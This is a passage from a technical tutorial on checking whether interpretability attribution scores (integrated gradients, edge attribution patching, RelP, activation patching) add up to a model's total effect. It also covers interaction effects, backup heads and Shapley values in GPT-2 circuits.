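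Scores computed along any smooth path from the baseline to the input sum to the change in output, but different paths divide that change differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so it gets the whole change of 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which changes the features one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each feature one half. Both sets of scores sum to 1 and pass the check, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

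### The need for a baseline

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows why the formula has to subtract $F(x')$. Suppose a function always outputs 5. No feature affects the output, so sensitivity (b) requires every score to be zero. Without the subtraction, the scores would also have to sum to 5, which is impossible. Subtracting $F(x') = 5$ makes the required sum 5 − 5 = 0.

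In circuit discovery, the corrupted prompt is the baseline. For the Mary and John task, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so the scores should sum to 3.77. In another of its tasks, the model names the country of a given capital, and the corrupted prompt contains a different capital. The logit difference there is 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones, so the scores should sum to 12.84. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recommends reporting the baseline and the path with any attribution, since the scores have no meaning without them.

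### Which scores to add

Internal nodes depend on one another, so adding all their scores usually counts the same effect several times. If a signal passes through three linear nodes in a row and changes the metric by 2, each node has a score of 2. All three scores are correct, but they sum to 6.

The scores should sum to the total effect only when the nodes form a complete cut, a set that every path from input to output crosses exactly once. In the chain, any single node is a complete cut. In a transformer, the heads and MLP of one layer do not form one, because the residual stream carries information around them. The embeddings are a complete cut, and so is the residual stream at one depth across all token positions.

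Edges can form cuts too. All the edges leaving the embeddings make up a complete cut, as do all the edges entering the output, or all the edges that start before a chosen intermediate depth and end after it. Pruning removes some of these edges, so the check should be run before pruning.

### Flow in and flow out

Edge attribution patching applies the gradient estimate to edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* multiplies the metric by −1 to get a loss $L$, which makes the total effect equal to the rise in $L$ when the corrupted prompt replaces the clean one. The score of an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

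$$e_{u\to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean run.

The chain rule gives an exact identity for a node's outgoing edges. Each later node's input is a plain sum of earlier outputs, so a small change in $z_u$ changes all of those inputs by the same amount. The gradient with respect to $z_u$ is therefore the sum of the gradients at the later inputs, and

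$$\sum_v e_{u\to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \sum_v \nabla_v L = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_{z_u} L.$$

The right-hand side is the node's own attribution patching score. Any difference beyond rounding means the code has a bug, such as a missing edge to the output. Attention heads are easy to get wrong because each has separate query, key and value inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, including a separate edge to each of these inputs. If the code omits one of these edges, the identity will fail for every earlier node.

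Incoming edges behave differently. Let $x_v$ and $x'_v$ be the clean and corrupted inputs of $v$, let $f_v$ be the function it computes, and let $J_v$ be the derivative of $f_v$ at the clean input. The two sums are

$$\text{in}_v = \big(J_v (x'_v - x_v)\big)^{\top} \nabla_{z_v} L, \qquad \text{out}_v = \big(f_v(x'_v) - f_v(x_v)\big)^{\top} \nabla_{z_v} L.$$

The incoming sum uses the change in the node's output predicted by linear extrapolation, and the outgoing sum uses the actual change. If the node acts linearly between the two inputs, the sums agree. Otherwise the gap, $\text{out}_v - \text{in}_v$, measures the node's nonlinearity in the direction that affects the loss. A gap of zero does not prove that the node is linear, since errors can cancel or lie in directions that don't affect the loss.

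For example, suppose a ReLU node has a clean input of 2, a corrupted input of −1 and an output gradient of 1. The incoming edge scores sum to −3, but the node's output falls only from 2 to 0, so the outgoing edge scores sum to −2. If the clean and corrupted inputs are swapped, the incoming scores sum to 0 because the ReLU is flat at the clean input, while the outgoing scores sum to 2.

These gaps also account for any shortfall in the total. Every edge leaves one node and enters another, so the sum of all outgoing flows equals the sum of all incoming flows. Rearranging gives

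$$L(\text{corrupted}) - L(\text{clean}) = \text{out}_{\text{embeddings}} + \sum_v (\text{out}_v - \text{in}_v),$$

where the last sum includes the output node, whose outgoing flow is defined as the actual change in the loss. If the scores leaving the embeddings sum to 2.5 when the total effect is 3.77, the gaps add up to 1.27. Listing them by node shows where the linear estimate breaks down, and therefore where exact patching is most worth its cost.

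### A product of two inputs

A small example shows how much the choice of gradient matters. Let $F = xy$, with both inputs equal to 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the scores should sum to 1.

| Where the gradient comes from | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean end | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of five steps | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
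| Average of the two ends | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exact integral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the corrupted end to the clean end, both gradients equal $\alpha$, so their exact average is 0.5. The five steps, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, give an average of 0.6. These right-endpoint steps include the clean end but not the corrupted one, so the average is too high whenever the gradient is rising. With $m$ steps the scores sum to $1 + 1/m$, which is 1.05 for 20 steps and 1.01 for 100.

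A failed sum does not always mean that the individual scores are wrong. Setting $x$ to 0 while $y$ stays at 1 lowers the output by 1, and so does setting $y$ to 0 while $x$ stays at 1. The clean-end scores predict both changes exactly, but they sum to twice the total effect because setting either input to 0 removes the whole effect. The exact integral gives each input a score of 0.5. These scores have the right sum, but they match neither the effect of noising each input, which is 1, nor the effect of denoising it, which is 0.

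### Where EAP-IG scores should sum to the total

EAP-IG combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* runs the model on blends of the clean embeddings $z$ and the corrupted embeddings $z'$ and averages the gradients:

$$e_{u\to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right).$$

With $m = 1$ this is ordinary edge attribution patching, and the paper uses $m = 5$. The scores of a node's outgoing edges still sum exactly to the node's score, because the chain rule holds at every step.

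The scores of the edges leaving the embeddings should sum to the total effect, apart from the error of using finitely many steps. The scores at deeper cuts may not, even with infinitely many steps. The formula multiplies each activation's overall change by a plain average of the gradients, which is guaranteed to give the correct sum only if the activations move in a straight line at constant speed. The embeddings move this way, but later activations generally do not.

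In a chain where $h = x^2$ and $F = h^2$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 changes $F$ by 1, and integrating the gradient of $F$ over $x$ also gives 1. At the hidden node, the gradient of $F$ with respect to $h$ is $2h = 2x^2$, which averages 2/3 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying this average by the total change in $h$, which is 1, gives 2/3 instead of 1, even though $h$ is a complete cut.

Multiplying each gradient by the step that the activation actually takes fixes this. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defines a hidden neuron's score this way and calls it conductance:

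$$\text{conductance}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\, \frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that computing a unit's conductance is equivalent to integrating gradients along the path that the hidden units follow. The conductances of the units in any complete cut therefore sum to the total change in output, and the conductance of $h$ in the example is 1.

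A variant by Marks and colleagues blends the activations themselves, one sublayer at a time. If the sublayer is a complete cut, such as the whole residual stream after an MLP, its scores should sum to the total effect. If the sublayer is a block of attention heads, its scores should sum to the effect of corrupting that whole block while everything before it stays clean. Comparing that sum with the total effect would produce a spurious failure. This variant needs a separate set of $m$ runs for each sublayer, so the number of runs grows with the depth of the model.

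Five steps are few for input attribution, where *Have Faith in Faithfulness* cites a recommendation of 20 to 300 steps to get within 5%. The paper found that circuits were similarly faithful with any number of steps above two. It suggests that clean and corrupted prompts are closer together than, for example, a photograph and a black image, and that accurate integration may not matter much for finding circuits. Choosing edges depends mainly on their ranking, so an error that inflates all scores by a similar factor does little harm. In the paper's tests, even averaging the gradients at the two ends of the path did about as well as EAP-IG on five of six tasks. Interpreting a score as a share of the total effect requires more steps.

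### Changing the backward rules

Another way to make scores add up is to change how gradients pass backward through the network. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, do this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among earlier nodes one layer at a time. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats some factors as constants:

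- **Normalization:** the divisor is constant. Doubling the input of a normalization step leaves its output unchanged, so activation times the ordinary gradient sums to nearly zero. With a constant divisor, it sums to the output.
- **Attention:** the attention weights are constant, as in an attribution graph.
- **Activation functions:** functions such as GELU have the form $x\,\Phi(x)$, and $\Phi(x)$ is constant.
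- **Products:** the gradient is halved. For $xy$, activation times gradient gives $xy$ for each factor and $2xy$ in total, so halving restores the correct sum.

In the product example, these rules give $x$ and $y$ scores of 0.5 each at the clean end, using a single backward pass instead of an integral.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that automatically describes attribution graphs, uses RelP to trace MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The paper states that activation times modified gradient, summed over all positions and dimensions of the residual stream at one layer, equals the output logit. That sum covers a complete cut, but the neurons in ADAG's circuits come from many layers, so their scores need not sum to the logit. Leaving out inputs also breaks the total. ADAG excludes the start-of-text marker from its neurons' input scores, although most of the attribution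 in later layers goes to that marker.

ADAG's total is the whole logit, not a difference between two prompts, so the argument about constant functions applies. Suppose a network divides a nonzero number $x$ by its absolute value and squares the result. The output is always 1, but the rules for normalization and products give $x$ a score of 1. The scores add up to the output but violate sensitivity (b).

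RelP's patching scores multiply the modified gradient by the difference between activations on two prompts, and conservation does not guarantee that these scores sum to the change in output. With $F = xy$, suppose the original values are (1, 1) and the patched values are (2, 0). The scores are 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 0, but the output falls by 1. A conservation check for RelP should therefore use the original activations instead of the difference.

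Sundararajan and colleagues object to relevance propagation because it violates implementation invariance. The chain rule makes ordinary gradients independent of how one breaks a function into steps, but modified gradients may not be. For example, RelP gives each factor of a product $ab$ half the credit if the product is a gate, but gives $b$ all of it if $a$ is an attention weight and $b$ is the value it multiplies. Both divisions sum to $ab$, so passing the check does not show which is better. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that users have to choose suitable rules for each model. The objection is strongest for scores on inputs. It is less clear that a circuit, which describes one implementation, should satisfy implementation invariance.

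### Tests that pass automatically

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to track nested brackets, and set numerical pass marks for its tests before the analysis. Two of the tests required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of replacing a component's activation with its average. Attribution patching predicted these effects very poorly, with negative correlations on three of five training runs. When McCann switched to integrated gradients with 32 steps, the correlation exceeded 0.9995 on every run.

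We learn almost nothing about the mechanism from that success. McCann moved one component at a time from its average to its actual value while holding the others fixed. The sum-to-output property makes the integral over that path equal to the effect of replacing the component, so the prediction and the measurement are the same number up to integration error. McCann acknowledges this, calling the result a "tautological pass". McCann also ran a test that could fail, using one model's integrated gradients to predict effects in a separately trained model after aligning the two. It did fail, with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69.

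McCann nevertheless recommends integrated gradients as the default predictor of patching effects in trained models. That use requires 32 gradient evaluations per component to predict an effect that one ablation run measures directly, so integrated gradients is a poor substitute for patching, though it is a good test of the integration code.

The ordinary sum check is also weak evidence about individual scores. It tests only their sum, so shuffling the scores among the nodes of a cut doesn't change the result. If the scores are rescaled to match the change in output, the check always passes and provides no evidence about them.

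### A study that publishes its gap

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports the numerical gap in detail and does not rescale the scores. The method attributes predictions to input features, such as the activity of genes, and passes some of a feature's credit to the features that cause it. It deliberately violates sensitivity (b), because a gene that the model does not use can still get credit for influencing one that it does. The scores should still sum to the change in output.

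One study of a causal version of integrated gradients measures the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. It adds up the absolute gaps over all samples and divides by the summed absolute changes in output, which avoids dividing by any single change close to zero. On synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features and 100 integration steps, the causal version had a gap between 0.14% and 0.20%. Ordinary integrated gradients had a gap of less than one part in ten million, but the model was linear, so its gradient was the same everywhere and only rounding error remained. On real gene data with a neural network, the median absolute gap was 0.0033 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.0675 for the causal version, which also has to estimate how each feature moves along the path.

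Michiels and colleagues also varied the number of steps on the synthetic data, and the gap roughly halved each time the number doubled. The error in the product example, $1/m$, follows the same pattern. Doubling the steps therefore helps diagnose a failed sum. If the gap halves, it comes from the integration, but if it levels off, that points to a bug, an incomplete cut, or a formula that does not conserve the total at that depth.

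## Checking whether separate effects add up to the total effect

Integrated gradients sum to the total effect because they divide a single change among the nodes. Activation patching runs a separate experiment for each node, so the results need not add up to the total effect, even if each one is exact. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average logit difference of 2.57 in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Ablating the three Name Mover heads changed it by only 0.28. Ablating them along with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

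The missing damage comes from interaction, which can make the sum of the separate effects smaller than the total effect, as here, or larger. Unlike the first-order error of gradient estimates, interaction is a property of the network, so more careful measurement does not remove it.

### The four outcomes of patching one node

Every node in a transformer has a bypass, a set of routes that carry information past it. For an MLP block, the bypass is the residual stream, to which the block's output is added. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer. Patching a node changes what it adds to the stream, but the bypass still carries activations from the original prompt. Later layers then apply nonlinear functions to the combination of the two.

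The node and its bypass can each carry clean or corrupted values, so the metric has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Node | Bypass | Run that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y_{11}$ | clean | clean | clean prompt, no patch |
| $Y_{10}$ | clean | corrupted | denoising |
| $Y_{01}$ | corrupted | clean | noising |
| $Y_{00}$ | corrupted | corrupted | corrupted prompt, no patch |

The total effect, TE, is $Y_{11} - Y_{00}$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split it into a pure indirect effect (PIE), a pure direct effect (PDE) and an interaction (INT):

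$$\text{PIE} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}, \qquad \text{PDE} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}, \qquad \text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

The pure indirect effect is what the node restores by itself, and the pure direct effect is what the bypass restores by itself. The interaction is whatever appears or disappears when both are clean. Adding the three cancels everything except $Y_{11} - Y_{00}$:

$$\text{TE} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}.$$

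Denoising measures PIE. Noising measures $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$, the natural indirect effect (NIE), and

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}.$$

A node's noising score minus its denoising score is therefore its interaction with the bypass, INT. Both equations are identities, so only the size of INT is informative. A researcher who has already noised every node needs only one more run per node to compute INT.

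PIE and PDE are path-specific effects, meaning that each is the change that reaches the output along a chosen set of routes while all other routes keep their corrupted values. PIE uses the routes through the node, and PDE uses the routes that avoid it. The noising effect can't be interpreted as a path-specific effect unless the interaction is zero. Researchers in causal inference call the obstacle a "recanting witness", which is a variable that feeds both the route of interest and a route around it. In a transformer, the residual stream just before a node is always such a variable.

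The names vary between papers. For example, Judea Pearl's original natural indirect effect is the quantity Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE, so it is safer to state which prompt the run started from than to rely on the name.

### AND, OR and addition

Suppose the node and its bypass each carry 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, and the output combines them in one of three ways:

| Output | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{00}$ | PIE | PDE | INT | NIE |
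|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Addition | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither input to AND has an effect alone, so the whole effect is interaction. With OR, either input alone produces the full effect, so adding the separate effects counts it twice, and the interaction of −1 corrects for this.

We can treat the two inputs as two nodes and add up their scores. With AND, the noising scores sum to 2 and the denoising scores to 0, although the total effect is 1. With OR, the noising scores sum to 0 and the denoising scores to 2. Both sums match the total only with addition.

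A matching sum does not prove that effects are additive. For example, if the output is an AND of two nodes plus an OR of two others, the total effect is 2 when all four nodes switch from 1 to 0. Noising gives the four nodes scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and denoising gives them 0, 0, 1 and 1. Both sums equal the total effect, even though no node has an additive effect. Subtracting each node's denoising score from its noising score gives +1, +1, −1 and −1, and these nonzero gaps show that the nodes interact.

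A mismatch can also arise without a nonlinearity. In a linear chain, the nodes' patching scores sum to more than the total effect, as do their gradient scores, even though no node interacts with its bypass.

### Interaction in GPT-2

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show what controls the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in the outputs of the node and its bypass between the two prompts, and let $\Psi$ be the metric as a function of the residual stream that the node writes to. The four outcomes are the values of $\Psi$ at the corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. INT is the difference between the node's effect along one side and its effect along the opposite side. If $\Psi$ is linear over the parallelogram, the two effects are equal and INT is zero. In general,

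$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram, and the maximum runs over the same region. For the product $xy$, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, the relevant second derivative is 1 and so are both changes, which gives an interaction of 1.

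The bound implies that similar prompts leave little room for interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in a model by noising and by denoising and correlated the two rankings:

| Task and change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changes number | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
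| Gender bias, one pronoun changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, different starting year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, different starting year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The pattern mostly fits the bound, but the gender-bias prompts also differ by only one word, and their correlation is only 0.603. Most heads have very little effect on any one task, so part of the disagreement may come from how scores near zero are ordered.

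Individual heads show the effect more clearly. These averages come from 1,000 Mary and John prompts with three unrelated names as the corruption. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9:

| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
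| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 ranks first of 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Its output contains the name Mary, so inserting that output into the corrupted run directly raises the correct name's logit. When L9H9 is noised in the clean run, other heads compensate for most of the loss. L5H5 helps to detect the repeated name. Restoring it alone has no effect, because the corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so the Name Movers have no correct name to copy. L10H7 pushes towards the wrong answer, and does less harm when the rest of the model is clean.

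The denoising effects behind these averages vary widely across prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation across prompts is larger than the absolute value of the mean.

### Compiled test programs

Researchers often test discovery methods on small transformers with a known circuit. Many of these come from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interaction in 129 such programs. In 99 of them, it never exceeded 0.00001 for any node or pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half the cases where patching the node changed the output.

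The effects usually add because the compiler, Tracr, stores each program variable in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The node's output and the information in the bypass therefore usually don't enter the same nonlinear function. They can interact only if an operation combines the node's output with something else that the corruption changed, for example by comparing two counts.

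On the 99 programs, noising and denoising necessarily give every node the same score. A method that fails badly on AND or OR structures could still recover the programs' circuits perfectly, so its success there is no evidence of how it would handle the backup heads in GPT-2.

### Effects of groups of nodes

A node's interaction with its bypass does not identify which other nodes are involved. For that, Vaidyanathan and colleagues expand the effect of noising a whole group. If $Y(C)$ is the metric when every node in group $C$ has its corrupted value and everything else starts from the clean prompt, then

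$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} \text{xINT}(T).$$

For a pair, the cross-interaction xINT is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects. For a larger group, it is the part of the joint effect that the group's smaller subsets don't account for. In the greater-than task, ablating the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the metric by 0.374, ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The separate effects add up to 0.891, so the cross-interaction is the remaining 0.216.

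The same accounting works for the 26-head Mary and John circuit. Noising all 26 heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75. The separate noising effects in the paper's table sum to about 5.66, so the cross-interactions come to about −0.91. Splitting each noising effect into PIE and INT gives

$$4.75 \approx 3.51 + 2.15 - 0.91.$$

The 2.15 is the sum of individual interactions of +7.25 and −5.10. The interactions behind the noising scores are larger than the joint effect, even though the summed scores differ from the joint effect by only 0.91.

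Noising all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by only 3.68, less than noising the 26 circuit heads alone. The drop is also smaller on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompts. When the circuit heads are intact, noising the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model. When the circuit heads are already noised, noising the other heads raises it by 1.08, so they must have been pushing towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is the difference between these two effects, −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52.

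### Reading the sign

The two kinds of interaction have opposite signs for the same structure. For an AND of two nodes, noising either node alone has an effect of 1, and noising both also has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is −1, while INT is +1. For an OR, the separate effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the cross-interaction is +1 and INT is −1. Backup heads resemble an OR, which is why joint ablation does more damage than the sum of the separate ablations.

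When ablating features together has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, papers often interpret the difference as redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated features in a model of gene activity, one at a time and in groups. On average, the joint effect was 0.74 times the sum of the single effects for pairs, and 0.59 times the sum for triplets from the same biological pathway. Of 5,000 triplet effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and 0.14% were larger. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once.

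A gate that needs three features fails completely when any one of them is missing, so each single ablation does the full damage and the joint ablation has only a third of the summed effects. A ratio of 0.59 between the joint effect and the summed effects could reflect such gates, features that relay one another's signals, or performance that cannot fall below some floor, and ablations alone do not show which. Starting from a run with all the features ablated, restoring them one at a time and then together would reveal any gates.

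The same ambiguity arises in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, ablating a set of attention heads and a set of MLP neurons together had an effect 24% smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The study interprets this as overlap between the two pathways, but describes the result as a single measurement without replication, so there is good reason to leave the mechanism open.

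Pairwise effects can miss an interaction among three inputs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses an output that is 1 when an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. If random bits replace the missing inputs, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when one or two inputs are known. Every single-input and pairwise effect is therefore zero, and the total effect comes from the three-way interaction. Some pairwise scores are correctly zero here, but others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give values of ±1/4 for pairwise interactions that do not exist.

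One remedy is to measure every subset of heads. Aghilar and colleagues did this for ten heads of the Mary and John circuit, which have 1,024 combinations. The full circuit has 26 heads and about 67 million combinations.

### Backup heads

Backup heads are the best-known case of interaction, and researchers first noticed them by comparing a node's direct effect with its total effect. In papers on language models, these terms often don't mean the PDE and TE defined above. The direct effect is what the node's own output adds to a logit without passing through any later node. The total effect is the change in the logit when one ablates the node and lets everything after it recompute. The difference between the two is the indirect effect.

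In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer had a total effect smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. In their main example, ablating the attention layer at depth 18 caused a later attention layer, at depth 20, to contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain these repairs.

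Heimersheim and Nanda, citing this work, put the repair at about 70%, so noising shows about 30% of the original head's effect.

A node's direct and total effects can also differ for more ordinary reasons. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) examined 45 nodes in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it answered multiple-choice questions. The two nodes with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, possibly because other nodes act as backups or later layers tone down overconfident answers. One head in layer 24 had a far larger total effect than direct effect because it mainly passes information to the heads that select the answer letter.

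Backup heads can be found without measuring every subset. Gong and colleagues ablate a known group of heads and measure how much each remaining head's effect grows. They prove that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions of every order with the ablated group. In an OR of two nodes, ablating the first raises the second's effect from 0 to 1, and this increase is their interaction. Scoring every candidate takes two runs per head plus two shared runs, but the researcher has to know the primary group beforehand.

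They also prove that scores from the intact model alone cannot distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a head that does nothing, because both can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. On the Mary and John task, their method separated the eight documented backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score from the intact model reached 0.665. Ablating other groups of three heads, matched for damage, gave only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are ablated and not just on disturbing the model.

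The label "backup" still covers heads that behave differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L10H2's noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 after the Name Movers are removed, as expected of a backup. L11H2 switches from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But three of the four heads that most resemble Name Movers have almost the same effect with or without the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight heads using a cut-off they admitted was arbitrary, and they ablated heads by substituting average activations instead of those from a single corrupted prompt, which may account for some of the difference.

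### Patching in sequence and Shapley values

One can always force exact effects to add up by patching nodes cumulatively. The experimenter corrupts one node in a complete cut, leaves it corrupted while corrupting the next, and continues to the end. If $Y_k$ is the metric after $k$ nodes, the steps sum to

$$(Y_0 - Y_1) + (Y_1 - Y_2) + \cdots + (Y_{n-1} - Y_n) = Y_0 - Y_n,$$

because all the intermediate values cancel. With every node in the cut corrupted, $Y_n$ is the corrupted outcome, so the right-hand side is the total effect.

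However, the individual scores depend on the order. For an AND, whichever node comes first gets a score of 1 and the other gets 0, while for an OR the scores are reversed.

Averaging over all orders removes this arbitrariness and gives the Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) gives the formula in this form:

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ f(P_k^{\pi} \cup \{k\}) - f(P_k^{\pi}) \right].$$

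Here $\pi$ runs over all orderings of the nodes, $P_k^{\pi}$ is the set of nodes that come before $k$ in $\pi$, and $f$ gives the value of a set. In a patching experiment, $f$ would be how much the metric falls when we corrupt that set.

If the only two players are a node and its bypass, the node's Shapley value is $\text{PIE} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{INT}$, the average of its denoising and noising scores. For L9H9 this is 1.43, which neither experiment would produce. The average also doesn't distinguish an AND from an OR, because each input gets 0.5 in both cases.

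*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applied the idea to multilingual transformers. It switched attention heads on and off, and defined a set's value as the task score with only those heads on, minus the score with every head off. The heads' individual scores therefore sum to the contribution of all the heads together, which differs from the gap between a clean and a corrupted prompt.

Exact Shapley values require the outcome for every subset, about $2 \times 10^{43}$ of them for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. In practice, researchers sample random orderings of the nodes and run the model once per node in each ordering. The steps of any single ordering sum to the total effect, so the average over samples does too, even with far too few samples for reliable individual scores. Passing the sum check therefore doesn't show that enough orderings were sampled.

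### Whether to remove interaction or report it

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* runs a discovery method with both noising and denoising, then compares the two circuits to sort edges into gates. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates, where effects add. Combining the two circuits should recover all three types of gate.

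Ablations in GPT-2 small supported the gate labels. Removing two edges from an AND gate did little more damage than removing one. Removing one edge from an OR gate did almost nothing, and removing two edges from an ADDER gate did considerably more damage than removing one. OR gates mostly connected heads with the same function, and AND gates connected heads with different functions.

The sorting depends on cut-offs, though. If noising keeps many more edges than denoising, some additive edges will look like AND edges, so the paper keeps the two circuits about the same size. Even then, the sorting can miss a strong interaction. If the rule kept the top 26 heads by each method, L9H9 would be classed as additive because it ranks twelfth by noising and first by denoising, yet its interaction is almost as large as its denoising effect. The paper also acknowledges that its scheme does not cover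 gates such as XOR.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue for reporting interaction as a result in its own right, since each way of removing it loses something:

- Ranking heads by denoising drops eight of the nine heads that detect and relay the repeated name from the top 26.
- Swapping the two names instead of using unrelated ones makes the interaction very small, but noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26.
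- A gate label can merge different relationships. S-Inhibition heads have negative cross-interactions with the heads that supply them with information and positive ones with the Negative Name Movers, although both of these groups have positive INT.

Another approach is to stop other nodes from compensating. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) does this by holding some later heads at their clean values while noising a group. With ordinary noising, the backup heads score 0.74 and the Name Movers score 0.14. When the researchers hold heads fixed and average over the choice of which ones to hold, the Name Movers score 1.16 and the backup heads score 0.60.

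Holding all eligible later heads fixed gave a more intuitive ranking but did not reliably produce better circuits. It lowered all three of the study's quality scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and had mixed results on a third model. The study's full method, which learns a ranking by noising sets of heads, did only slightly better with its default settings than exact noising of one head at a time. It averaged 0.65 against 0.64 on a score for how much removing a small circuit hurts the task. Its clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, where it took about 15 minutes instead of 97.

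Interaction may therefore matter less for choosing a circuit than for interpreting the effect sizes reported for it. Reporting the interaction is the better default, because it takes one extra run per node and keeps information that Shapley values and gate labels discard.

### What to do about a large gap

Separate effects may not add up to the total because the nodes do not form a complete cut, so this is the first thing to check. If some nodes relay signals to others, the sum will not match the total, and the solution is to choose a different set of nodes or patch the group jointly.

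If the nodes do form a cut, the researcher should compute each node's noising and denoising effects on each prompt and list the differences. They should do this even when the sums match, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a large gap, but an interaction about as large as the effects being discussed is too large to ignore.

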